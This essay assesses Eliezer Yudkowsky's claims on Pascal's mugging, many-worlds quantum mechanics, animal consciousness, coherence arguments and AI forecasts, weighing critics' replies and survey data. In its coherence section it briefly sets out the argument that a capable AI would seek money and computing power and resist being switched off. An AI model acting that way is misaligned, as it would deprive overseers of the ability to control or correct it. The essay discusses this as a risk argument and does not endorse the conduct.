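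Dai had been thinking about copying and probability since at least 1997, when he, Yudkowsky and Bostrom discussed it on the same mailing list. He suspected that anticipation is an evolved habit that will mislead us once minds can be copied. UDT doesn't use anticipation, but he couldn't see how to translate what people want into UDT's terms. One example is whether someone who will be tortured in an hour should make as many untortured copies of themselves as they can before then. When a reader asked him for an update 12 years later, he knew of no significant progress and had mostly given up on the problem.

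This post is good evidence against the claim, made by Adelstein and others, that Yudkowsky is confident about nearly everything. He sets out five options, considers each fairly, says which ones repel him and endorses none. The post is weaker evidence about the disputes where critics accuse him of overconfidence, because on this question there was no settled expert view for him to reject. But it does suggest that his confidence is somewhat informative, since he doesn't express it about everything.

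### How huge payoffs outrun small probabilities

In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it sensible to bet on God. Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* replaces the infinite reward with a very large but finite stake. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is already about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

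Yudkowsky argues that a standard way of assigning probabilities doesn't make the mugger's story unlikely enough to justify the natural response of refusing to pay the $5. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves the starting probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. If the mugger's story took 1,000 bits, to use a made-up figure, it would start at about one in 10³⁰¹.

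- If the mugger threatens a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), the expected loss is 10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10³⁰¹, or 10⁻²⁰¹ lives, and you can ignore him.
- If he threatens a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), dividing by 10³⁰¹ removes 301 of those zeros, and the expected loss is still practically a googolplex.

The size of a number can grow far faster than the length of its description. For complexity alone to cancel a googolplex, the story would have to take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe, but "ten to the power of a googol" specifies the number in seven words.

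Yudkowsky rejects the objection that the mugger is equally likely to kill all those people if you *do* pay, so that the two possibilities cancel. He argues that nothing makes them cancel exactly. The mugger's words are at least very slight evidence for one over the other, and even the slightest difference, multiplied by a number this size, outweighs everything else. The problem also arises without a mugger, because a sum of expected utility over every describable possibility keeps including larger terms and never converges. Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved in 2007 that for one broad class of unbounded utility functions the expected utility of every act is undefined.

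Yudkowsky expected people to laugh at the mugger rather than pay. He worried that an AI would pay because it would follow the expected-utility calculation its designers had programmed. He said he had no satisfactory resolution and offered the problem to any analytic philosophers reading.

One of his readers pointed out that philosophers had already written about the problem. Vann McGee had proved that someone with an unbounded utility function who thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. The St Petersburg paradox, an 18th-century puzzle about a game with an infinite expected payout, raises similar doubts. Yudkowsky's contribution was to show how easily the problem arises from finite payoffs and a respectable rule for assigning probabilities.

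### From a blog to *Analysis*

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) brought the problem to *Analysis*, a leading philosophy journal, as a three-page dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal how likely it is that he has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. A footnote credits Yudkowsky with naming the problem.

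Yudkowsky complained in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that 1,000 quadrillion is far too small to cause difficulty, since he would happily assign a probability below one in 10¹⁸ to a random stranger controlling the universe. He is right that the dialogue does not compare how fast a promise's size and complexity grow. But Pascal names one probability for *any* promise before he hears the offer, so if he had said one in 10³⁰, the mugger would have promised more. Pascal had earlier become more doubtful as the promises grew, which was sensible, and his mistake is to stop doing so.

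### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested why the doubt should grow in proportion to the promise. If a googolplex people exist, at most a handful can have sole control over the fate of all the others, so before you look at any evidence, the chance that you are one of them is at most about one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky missed the point when Hanson first made it in the comments on the 2007 post, and understood it only after another reader restated it. By 2013 he was calling it a "leverage penalty" and thought Hanson's rationale was by far the best he had heard.

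The penalty cancels the size of the promise. If the mugger offers to save *N* lives and your chance of really having that power is one in *N*, the offer is worth about one life, whatever *N* is. If he then shows you evidence that is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he isn't, the offer is worth about a billion lives. Even without evidence, saving about one life in expectation would justify paying a stranger $5, so Yudkowsky also applies the penalty for complexity.

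He also raises a problem for the idea himself. If the mugger tore open the sky and showed you his control panel, you would still have to insist that he was lying, because a century of human experience couldn't supply enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. Yudkowsky calls such a person a "Muggle", after the people in the Harry Potter books who can't see magic. You would also have to reject simple equations that fit every measurement of dark energy if they implied that our descendants could number a googolplex, because they would give people on Earth too much influence.

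Yudkowsky noted that someone who multiplies correctly will pay once the sky opens, since a probability of a billion in *N*, multiplied by *N* lives, is still a billion lives. But this person would be paying while thinking the money almost infinitely unlikely to do any good. Yudkowsky found that reasoning suspiciously clever, and would rather admit at that point that his original probability had been wrong. He still ended the post by calling the combined penalty for leverage and complexity his best current idea, though he thought someone might soon find holes in it.

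He also worked out that the penalty doesn't stop people from believing they can affect the future of the observable universe. If that future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and about 10¹¹ people have lived on Earth so far, he put the prior chance of being one of those people at roughly one in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming those odds takes about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes deliver about a million bits a second. He regretted that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any charity with high stakes, such as those trying to prevent human extinction, whether or not its chances are small. The complaint is fair, because large stakes don't make a probability tiny, but it doesn't show that any particular charity's chances are good.

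### Objections to the penalty

The penalty depends on counting people, so a mugger can avoid it by offering paperclips to a machine built only to maximize them, or by threatening a single gigantic mind. Yudkowsky suggests counting every link in a chain of cause and effect instead of every person, which covers more cases but is harder to justify.

A more damaging objection starts from his own reaction to the torn sky. Suppose you would give the mugger a one in a thousand chance of telling the truth if you saw the sky tear, and you now think there is a one in 10¹² chance of ever seeing that. Then you must already give him at least a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being honest, vastly more than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky has the mugger make a version of this argument. He replies that people with limited computing power can't be perfectly consistent. A mathematician may give a theorem even odds and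 then become 90% confident when someone shows her a lemma that implies it. But his critics have the stronger argument, because the lemma changes her mind as soon as she thinks about it, whereas Yudkowsky has already thought about the torn sky and refuses to adjust his probability until it happens.

The leverage penalty also fits badly with Yudkowsky's own decision theory. Suppose a googolplex copies of you exist, and a mugger with real powers will approach one of them and kill the rest if that copy refuses to pay. An agent who chooses policies before making any observations considers what a policy of paying would achieve in that world, not how likely she is to be the copy he approaches. Paying would save nearly a googolplex lives. The world is improbable, but no leverage penalty applies to it, so she seems to have to pay.

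Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader, called the leverage penalty a "crude hack" in his 2017 post *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*. He thinks functional decision theory can solve the problem without it. He argues that robbers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over money when threatened with guns, and that paying people who tell wild stories would likewise attract more of them. He would therefore refuse the mugger at first but pay once the mugger opened the sky, because someone with that power has no need to lie for $5. A commenter pointed out that these are all consequences in the ordinary world. Unless something like the leverage penalty has already made the probability of the mugger's story negligible, a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any number of future swindles. Mowshowitz replied that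 his choice also guides everyone who reasons as he does, including the inhabitants of any worlds at stake. That lets him count vast stakes against paying, but he doesn't show that they are larger than the mugger's.

Many of Yudkowsky's readers prefer to cap utility, so that no outcome is more than some fixed number of times as good as another. The mugger then can't keep raising his offer forever. People's ordinary preferences seem to fit a cap. Suppose they had to choose between a certain future for 10¹⁰⁰ happy people and a 10% chance of one for 10¹⁰² people, with immediate extinction otherwise. Most would surely take the certain future, although the gamble has ten times the expected number of lives and involves no tiny probability.

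Putting a ceiling on utility has a drawback, which the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have made precise in work on tiny probabilities and enormous values. If you start with something good and certain, and repeatedly swap what you have for a slightly less likely but enormously better prize, you end up with a minute chance of a colossal prize. If every swap is an improvement, you should give up the sure thing for the long shot, as Pascal does. You can avoid that conclusion by refusing at least one swap, which means turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or by denying that a series of improvements leaves you better off. Someone with bounded utility has to refuse a swap. So replacing Solomonoff induction with a better rule for assigning probabilities wouldn't fully solve the mugging problem.

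Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the mugger in the alley, and Arnauld advises him to allow for the possibility that he is mistaken about his own expected utilities. They then discuss how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings. Yudkowsky had asked in 2007 what a reasoner should do when the expected utility calculation favors paying but everything else counts against it, and Russell was still working on that question 15 years later.

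## Many-worlds quantum mechanics and animal consciousness

Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't solve his anthropic puzzles, but he writes much more confidently about quantum mechanics and animal minds. In 2008 he wrote that the many-worlds interpretation "wins outright", and he has argued that pigs have no experiences. Specialists contest both claims, though he could still be right. Critics often fail to distinguish three faults: reaching a wrong conclusion, holding a defensible one too firmly, and misreporting what experts think.

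### The measurement problem

Quantum mechanics describes a particle with a wavefunction, a mathematical object that changes smoothly over time according to Schrödinger's equation. If you fire a photon at a half-silvered mirror, the equation gives a wavefunction with two parts, one in which the photon went through and one in which it bounced off. Physicists call this a superposition. If the two paths meet again, the parts interfere and produce a pattern that depends on both, so the superposition isn't just ignorance about which way the photon went.

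When there is a detector in each path, though, only one of them clicks. Schrödinger's equation doesn't predict this. If it also applies to the detectors, it predicts a superposition of one clicking and the other clicking, and if it applies to the physicist who looks at them, it predicts a superposition of the physicist seeing each result. The usual remedy is to add a rule that measurement makes the wavefunction "collapse" to one of its parts. Under the Born rule, the chance of each part is the square of its amplitude, which is roughly the part's size in the wavefunction. The resulting predictions are extremely accurate, but they leave open the measurement problem of what counts as a measurement and why detectors, which are made of atoms, don't obey the same equation as atoms.

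In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the wavefunction never collapses. In his view, both physicists exist, and each sees one result. Their brains differ in so many particles that the two parts of the wavefunction no longer interfere noticeably, so each part behaves like a separate world. This loss of interference is called decoherence. According to Quanta Magazine, physicists largely ignored Everett's idea until Bryce DeWitt explained it in *Physics Today* in 1970.

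### Yudkowsky's case against collapse

Many people's first objection is that Everett adds countless unseen worlds to avoid one small rule. In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that the worlds follow from supposing that the equation that governs photons also governs people. Occam's razor, as he understands it, penalises extra laws, not extra things, so it counts against the claim that the equation stops applying somewhere between photons and people. He sees no more reason to suspect this than to suspect that spinning black holes violate conservation of angular momentum.

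He also thinks collapse would be such a strange law that physicists should have rejected it. In *Collapse Postulates*, he lists eight ways it would differ from everything else in quantum mechanics or in all of physics. For example, it would be the only random process, the only discontinuous one and the only one with a faster-than-light influence.

Yudkowsky uses relativity to try to rule out every theory with a single world. Suppose two people, light-years apart, each measure one of a pair of entangled photons, with their instruments set at 20 degrees to each other. Each person gets either result half the time, but when they meet and compare results, they match only about 12% of the time. The physicist John Bell proved in the 1960s that predetermined results carried by the photons can't explain all such correlations. Yudkowsky concludes that if each measurement has just one result, one measurement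 must affect the other faster than light. On the many-worlds view, both people split, and nothing has to travel between them before they meet.

Much of this is standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) credits the view with removing randomness and action at a distance from physics. Gibney's guide to five interpretations, *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (2025), lists trouble with relativity as a drawback of two of the main rivals.

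Yudkowsky's confidence is more unusual. He wrote that the debate "should have been over fifty years ago" and that there was "no rational controversy to teach". He blamed continued resistance on an accident of history and on physicists' poor grasp of the mathematics of Occam's razor. He also said he was speaking for physicists who dared not speak for themselves. He allowed that his relativity argument might have a hidden flaw and that an undiscovered law might be at work, but he thought there was no more reason to believe that only one Earth exists than that colliding top quarks break the conservation of energy.

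### Where the probabilities come from

Suppose a detector absorbs about 107 of every 1,000 photons of a certain kind, as the Born rule predicts. If each photon splits the experimenter into one version who sees an absorption and one who doesn't, then counting versions gives a chance of one half. After 1,000 photons, nearly all the versions would have seen about 500 absorptions and almost none would have seen about 107, yet experimenters always find about 107.

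This is a serious problem because measured frequencies are most of the evidence for quantum mechanics. If the many-worlds view can't explain why we should expect them, it undermines the evidence for the equation it relies on.

Everettians have several replies. David Deutsch and David Wallace use decision theory to argue that a rational person who knows she is about to split, and whose preferences meet certain conditions, must bet as though the Born rule gave the probabilities. Yudkowsky was suspicious of this, for much the same reason he later gave in his lottery puzzle, where caring only about the winners wouldn't change what he should expect to see. He preferred Robin Hanson's suggestion that large worlds disrupt very small ones, leaving survivors who see the right frequencies. When a reader objected that a small world could protect itself by becoming very different from the large ones,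 Yudkowsky answered that whatever made it more different would also make it smaller and more vulnerable.

Yudkowsky never claimed to have explained the Born rule. His best defence is that collapse theories don't explain it either, since they also just stipulate it. But in a collapse theory, the probabilities are at least the chances that one thing will happen and not another. If everything happens, it needs explaining what they are probabilities of, and Yudkowsky admitted that the explanation might involve a new fundamental law. It's hard to be sure that such a law would leave all the other worlds in place.

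### Rivals he dealt with quickly

The physicist David Bohm revived another way to avoid collapse in 1952. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and the wavefunction is a real wave that guides them. The theory is deterministic and has one world, and most of Yudkowsky's complaints about collapse don't apply to it. His relativity argument still applies, because the wave can link distant particles instantly.

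Yudkowsky made another argument against Bohm's theory in the comments on his essay. The theory keeps the whole wave, including the parts that contain no particles. The particles don't affect the wave, so any people whose thoughts exist as patterns in it would think and talk just as we do, with no way of knowing whether particles existed. The argument is clever, but it works only if a pattern in a wave can be a person. Yudkowsky thinks a mind is a kind of computation, so he would say it can. A Bohmian can reply that people are made of particles and that the empty parts of the wave contain nobody.

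"Spontaneous collapse" theories change Schrödinger's equation slightly so that wavefunctions sometimes collapse on their own. The more particles that interact, the sooner a collapse happens. Yudkowsky asked how a basic law of physics could pick out something as vague and large-scale as a world. In these theories no law has to, because collapse acts on particles and a single world results. The theories can be tested, and so far no experiment has found any sign of the change to the equation. That is evidence against them, but it is much weaker than the evidence against top quarks that violate conservation of energy.

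The biggest gap in his case is its treatment of "epistemic" views, which deny that the wavefunction is a physical thing. On these views, it only represents information about what a measurement will show, so collapse is no more mysterious than crossing out a horse's name when it loses, and none of the eight complaints applies. Yudkowsky calls this a "Get Out of Jail Free card" and says the equations couldn't predict so well unless they mirrored reality. That is a respectable argument, but he gives it two short paragraphs. A commenter on *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence* who had studied the subject complained that Yudkowsky had reduced the debate to Everett against collapse, when Niels Bohr, the founder of the orthodox view, didn't think wavefunctions were physical. The commenter objected mainly to the claim that many-worlds is *obviously* right.

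### Scott Aaronson's replies

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works on quantum computing, discussed many-worlds with Yudkowsky in a 2009 video. He agreed that it was a clear improvement on the Copenhagen interpretation, the orthodox view that grew out of Bohr's and Werner Heisenberg's work. But he wasn't persuaded that it did better on relativity, since no interpretation lets anyone send a signal faster than light. He also suggested that the least bad theory might still be wrong, comparing physicists to people arguing about the origin of life in 1700, before anyone had thought of natural selection.

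Yudkowsky answered that Aaronson was mixing up two kinds of uncertainty. Quantum mechanics may not be the final theory, but he thought its successor was no more likely to bring back a single world than a flat Earth. Aaronson disagreed, and said that many-worlds itself didn't bother him, but "the air of satisfaction that often comes with it" did.

In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson defended Yudkowsky against readers who called him pushy. He said Yudkowsky's intellectual ability wasn't in dispute and that anyone explaining evolution to a creationist would sound just as exasperated. But Yudkowsky considered many-worlds as settled as evolution, and Aaronson didn't.

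Aaronson gave his fullest reasons in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (2012), a reply to supporters such as Deutsch. He accepted that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory applies to the whole universe. But he called the inference "brittle" because one experiment could rule out the other worlds, whereas nobody can imagine a plausible discovery that would put the Earth back at the centre of the solar system. Researchers had proposed testing whether an object can be in a superposition of two places when its gravity would differ between them. If the expected interference failed to appear for a fundamental reason, there would be no need to believe in parallel copies of ourselves. He expected quantum mechanics to pass that test, but thought the odds were about 50/50 that it holds all the way up to everyday life.

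This is the best answer to Yudkowsky, because it holds even if nearly everything he says about simplicity is right. A simple law that has passed every test so far is the best guess about what happens in untested conditions, but the best guess can still have a fair chance of being wrong. Aaronson's even odds may be too pessimistic, but they are easier to justify than Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

Aaronson has since moved further from endorsing any one interpretation. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, he suggests that the best interpretation can differ from person to person, depending on their philosophical baggage.

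### What physicists think

In 2025 *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had published on quantum mechanics and received just over 1,100 replies. *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of Gibney's article, reports that 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% epistemic views, 15% many-worlds, 7% Bohmian mechanics and 4% spontaneous collapse. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite was correct. DrChinese reported on a physics forum, in *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*, that just 3% of all respondents both favoured many-worlds and were confident in it.

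*Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) asked a similar question through *Physics Magazine* a little later in 2025. Many-worlds did slightly worse, and more people chose "other" or "no opinion". *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier polls, and MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) gives the figures for one of them.

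| Poll | Respondents | Copenhagen | Many-worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland workshop, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 17% |
| Austrian conference, 2011 | 33 | 42% | 18% |
| Eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 6% |
| *Nature*, 2025 | about 1,100 | 36% | 15% |
| *Physics Magazine*, 2025 | 1,675 | 36% | 11% |

None of these is a random sample, and the results of conference polls depend heavily on who attends. At a 2013 meeting in Germany, for example, 63% favoured Bohm's interpretation and 4% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation.

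Yudkowsky's description of expert opinion became less accurate over time. In *And the Winner is… Many-Worlds!*, from June 2008, he wrote that a majority of theoretical physicists "may or may not" accept many-worlds, because polls conflicted. In a later LessWrong comment, he put its support at "a plurality and possibly a majority". A reader traced a favourable figure of 58% to an unpublished poll from 1991. Many-worlds doesn't come first in any poll in the table. Those polls include respondents who aren't theorists, but in *Nature*'s survey a third of the theorists chose Copenhagen, more than twice the share of all respondents who chose many-worlds.

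Only 20% of respondents who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose Copenhagen, which fits his suspicion that its popularity owes a lot to habit. But 47% of all respondents called the wavefunction a useful tool and only 36% thought it represented something real, so most of them reject the premise his argument starts from, and it's unlikely that they are all confused about Occam's razor.

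Many-worlds is a defensible conclusion, and the eminent physicist David Deutsch is nearly as insistent on it as Yudkowsky. Readers who checked Yudkowsky's physics found a wrong factor in his account of half-silvered mirrors, but the error didn't affect his argument. His main fault here was overconfidence, and he made it worse by overstating how many physicists agreed with him.

### Pigs and the inner listener

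Yudkowsky has treated agreement with his views on physics as a qualification for judging his views on animals. In a Facebook debate quoted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, he said that a reasonable outsider could follow his reasoning about pigs, unless they doubted physicalism or couldn't see why all remaining uncertainty about quantum mechanics should be about which version of many-worlds is true.

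Yudkowsky thinks pigs don't feel pain, whereas most people suppose they feel a simpler version of ours. He accepts that pigs have mental processes similar to the ones we feel as emotions. But he holds that there is "something it is like" to be a creature only if its mind models itself in certain ways, and that pigs lack the reflective self-awareness "that creates someone to listen". On this view, the processes involved in distress occur in a pig's brain without the pig feeling anything.

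Some philosophers have defended similar ideas. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state. Peter Carruthers used to argue on these grounds that animals aren't conscious, though he has since changed his mind. Daniel Dennett's early work may have denied animal consciousness too, but he later said without hesitation that chickens and octopuses are conscious. The commenter with a doctorate who defended Yudkowsky over zombies called the denial of animal consciousness an extreme minority view, but said that some serious experts have held it. So Adelstein goes too far when he says there is "quite literally, no good reason to believe it".

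### When reflection stops

The philosopher David Pearce, who took part in the debate, disputed the link between experience and reflection. Someone fleeing a fire in blind panic isn't reflecting on herself, yet her experience is horribly intense. The same goes for orgasms and many nightmares. When surgeons stimulate evolutionarily ancient parts of a patient's brain, the patient reports some of the strongest feelings there are.

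Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't totally sure people are conscious in such unreflective states. He took seriously the idea that he was conscious only when he wondered whether he was, though he thought it probably false. He said it wouldn't surprise him much if the average child developed an "inner listener" at six. Adelstein points out that he remembers being younger than six.

A better reply, which higher-order theorists usually give, is that the self-monitoring is automatic and we don't notice it, so a person can panic and still have it. This answers Pearce's examples, but it weakens the case against pig consciousness. A pig may well be unable to wonder whether it is conscious, but it might still keep track of its own states automatically. Yudkowsky needs a kind of reflection that a terrified person can still manage but a pig can't, and nothing Adelstein quotes from him describes one.

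### Evidence from other mammals

Most scientists who express a view think all mammals are conscious. Adelstein summarises two papers that help to explain why.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp compared brains, behaviour and human reports. Stimulating certain ancient brain regions produces particular emotions in people. Other mammals have the same regions, and they behave as one would expect if they felt those emotions. Animals also get addicted to opioids, and studies of which drugs they want predict quite well which ones people will get addicted to.

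Yudkowsky said he expected this kind of evidence, with researchers reporting that an area "lights up when humans are sad" and that pigs have it too. He said this would miss the point, because emotions are simpler than inner listeners. That is a fair answer to Panksepp, because shared emotional machinery shows that pigs feel something only if the machinery is enough for feeling, which Yudkowsky denies.

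His answer works less well against Anil Seth, Bernard Baars and David Edelman, who looked for signs of consciousness in general. When people are awake, their brains show fast, irregular, low-amplitude activity that spreads widely and involves the thalamus and cortex. This activity disappears in deep anaesthesia or coma. Other mammals have the same system, which is more than 100 million years old. These signs may not be sufficient for consciousness, so a defender of Yudkowsky could say that pigs lack some further ingredient. But the defender would then have to show that people need that ingredient to be conscious, and Pearce's examples suggest that they don't need deliberate reflection.

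Yudkowsky is therefore probably wrong about pigs, although nobody can prove it without an accepted theory of consciousness. He said openly that he had "no compunction" about disagreeing with specialists, and described himself as a specialist on reflectivity. But he got their evidence wrong because he guessed at it instead of looking it up. His guess fits Panksepp's work much better than it fits Seth's.

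Rob Wiblin, another participant, granted that an inner listener might be necessary for experience and might have evolved just before humans did. But he asked why anyone would start by assuming that animals lack one and then wait for proof that they have one. Yudkowsky said he might not be certain, but he wouldn't become less confident until someone offered a possibility he hadn't considered or a new problem for his theory. That is a poor rule when the theory has so little support. Adelstein is 92% confident that nearly all mammals are conscious, and gives 80% for reptiles, 60% for fish and 30% for insects.

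Yudkowsky replied to Adelstein's essay in 2023 and complained that it contained few quotations with dates and links. He answered its opening points and the section on zombies but declined to go through the rest, so he neither defended nor withdrew what he had said about pigs. Adelstein says many people have told him that Yudkowsky's view is why they aren't vegan. Relying on it this way makes sense only if it is very likely true, because even a one in ten chance that pigs suffer is a strong reason to care how farmers treat them.

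## Coherence arguments and forecasts about AI

No experiment can settle whether zombies are possible or one-boxing is rational, so people have to judge Yudkowsky on those questions by his arguments. Critics bring up his claims about AI because some had dates attached that have now passed, and also because the claims rest partly on decision theory. Yudkowsky expects very capable AI systems to behave as though they were maximising expected utility, and he supports this with coherence arguments.

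### Paying to go round in circles

A coherence argument shows that someone whose preferences don't fit together will give something up for nothing. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), gives an example set in 1955. A university has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), but you would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C), so you pay the dean $20 to swap them. Suppose you also prefer a third contract, B, to C, and prefer A to B. If each swap costs $20, you go from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. You now have your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

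Yudkowsky makes the same point with pizza toppings and a penny in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), then extends it to a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 to save one life while turning down a $100,000 machine that would save three, he could save more people by moving the money. Unless his choices fit some consistent price per life, there is a better way to spend the same budget, so he has to act as if he had set such a price, even if the idea disgusts him.

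A similar argument covers probabilities. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and always pay exactly $1.

Yudkowsky says that these arguments don't determine what anyone should want, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he thinks that if people can't catch a powerful AI wasting resources, it will appear to them to have consistent preferences. This matters for safety because nearly any goal is easier for an AI to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach after someone switches it off. If intelligence alone turned AI systems into maximisers, they could be dangerous even if nobody set out to build maximisers.

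### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the theorems are too easy to satisfy. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of the universe in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history, yet it threatens nobody. The professor would also be coherent if he wanted to spend the day bribing the dean. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the objection: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

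Shah denies that a theorem about consistent preferences shows that people will build goal-directed systems. He still thinks they probably will, and he wasn't arguing that AI is safe.

The same *Comment* accepts his logic but says he missed an important link between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also defends a link in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, though she argues for a pressure towards goals, not a guarantee. Another defender pointed to how developers train AI. If they reward good results, a system that runs in circles scores badly, and training removes the habit. Odd preferences about whole histories of the universe wouldn't survive such training.

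This is a good reply, but it adds the premise that the AI cares about outcomes. One commenter who strongly expects powerful AI to care about outcomes still complained that this defender's past writings had tended to assume the premise without arguing for it. Companies now train AI on tasks they grade by results, so the premise may well be true. But then the danger comes from training methods, which companies could in principle change, rather than from mathematics.

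The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different problem in *There are no coherence theorems*. The theorem people usually cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from four axioms about preferences and isn't about exploitation. Showing that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited requires a separate money-pump argument for each axiom.

Thornley thinks this fails for completeness, the axiom that for any two options you either prefer one or rank them exactly equal. Suppose you can't rank a job in Rome against a job in Paris, and a $100 bonus wouldn't settle it. If you have the Paris job with the bonus, and someone persuades you to swap it for Rome and then to swap Rome for Paris without the bonus, you have lost $100. But you can avoid this by never taking an option that you like less than one you already turned down. This rule never makes you act against a preference,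 and it blocks every pump of this kind.

Critics answered that someone who follows this rule looks from the outside as though they had ranked the jobs all along. That may be so, but Shah's robot looks like a maximiser from the outside too. Yudkowsky also can't easily object to letting earlier choices limit later ones, since people who follow functional decision theory stick to policies in much the same way.

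Money pumps are still a serious argument about what it is rational to prefer, but they are a weak basis for predicting how machines will behave, and Yudkowsky relied heavily on them for that. Ben Garfinkel writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that a 2016 introduction to AI risk by Yudkowsky put a coherence argument "front and center". Garfinkel counts this as an example of overconfidence, though he admits that the example only works for people who accept Shah's criticism of such arguments.

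### Garfinkel's examples

Garfinkel's 2022 post also lists several of Yudkowsky's forecasts. He says he chose them because they were bad, and that a full survey "would surely give a more positive impression". He normally disapproves of cherry-picking but thought it was fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often pointed to his own successes. He hadn't fully read some of the material, and he gave himself about a 50% chance of having to correct something.

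The table includes his three main examples and two other forecasts.

| Forecast | Made | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet arrives by 2010 | 1999 | Wrong |
| His own team's AI overtakes humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| A small team with little computing power builds an AI that rewrites itself and suddenly takes off | 2008 | Small team looks wrong, sudden take-off untested |
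| At least a 16% chance that AI can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | 2021 | It won gold in July 2025 |
| Misaligned AI will almost certainly kill everyone | By 2022 | Untested |

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain, so he believed humanity's best hope was to build a superintelligence first. Garfinkel concedes that it may be unfair to bring up something so old. He brings it up because it resembles Yudkowsky's present view that a new technology is about to kill everyone, and because he thinks how people reason at 20 is some evidence of how they will reason later.

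The second forecast came with a good deal of technical work, including a plan for a new programming language called Flare. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Yudkowsky has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. But Garfinkel says the mistake Yudkowsky discusses is his failure to see how hard it would be to make an AI safe, not his confidence that he could build one.

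In the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described his typical scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a few programmers have deep new insights, write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and set off an intelligence explosion. He argued that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look all that complicated, and that a small change in brain design separates people from chimpanzees. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", or roughly, data.

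Garfinkel says Yudkowsky suggested that the economy could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. This is a bit unfair, as Garfinkel's own footnote shows. Hanson brought up the number, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after some years of build-up and once the AI had nanotechnology. His forecast was still extreme and had little support. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

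### Computing power or insight?

Yudkowsky's scenario of a small project building advanced AI in a basement has held up badly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Hanson's point about data has also held up. Patel and Han trained small language models on combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the ratio might differ for the biggest models. Some of the gain from data also came from clever filtering, which is a kind of insight.

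Yudkowsky does better on another measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what AI can do. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

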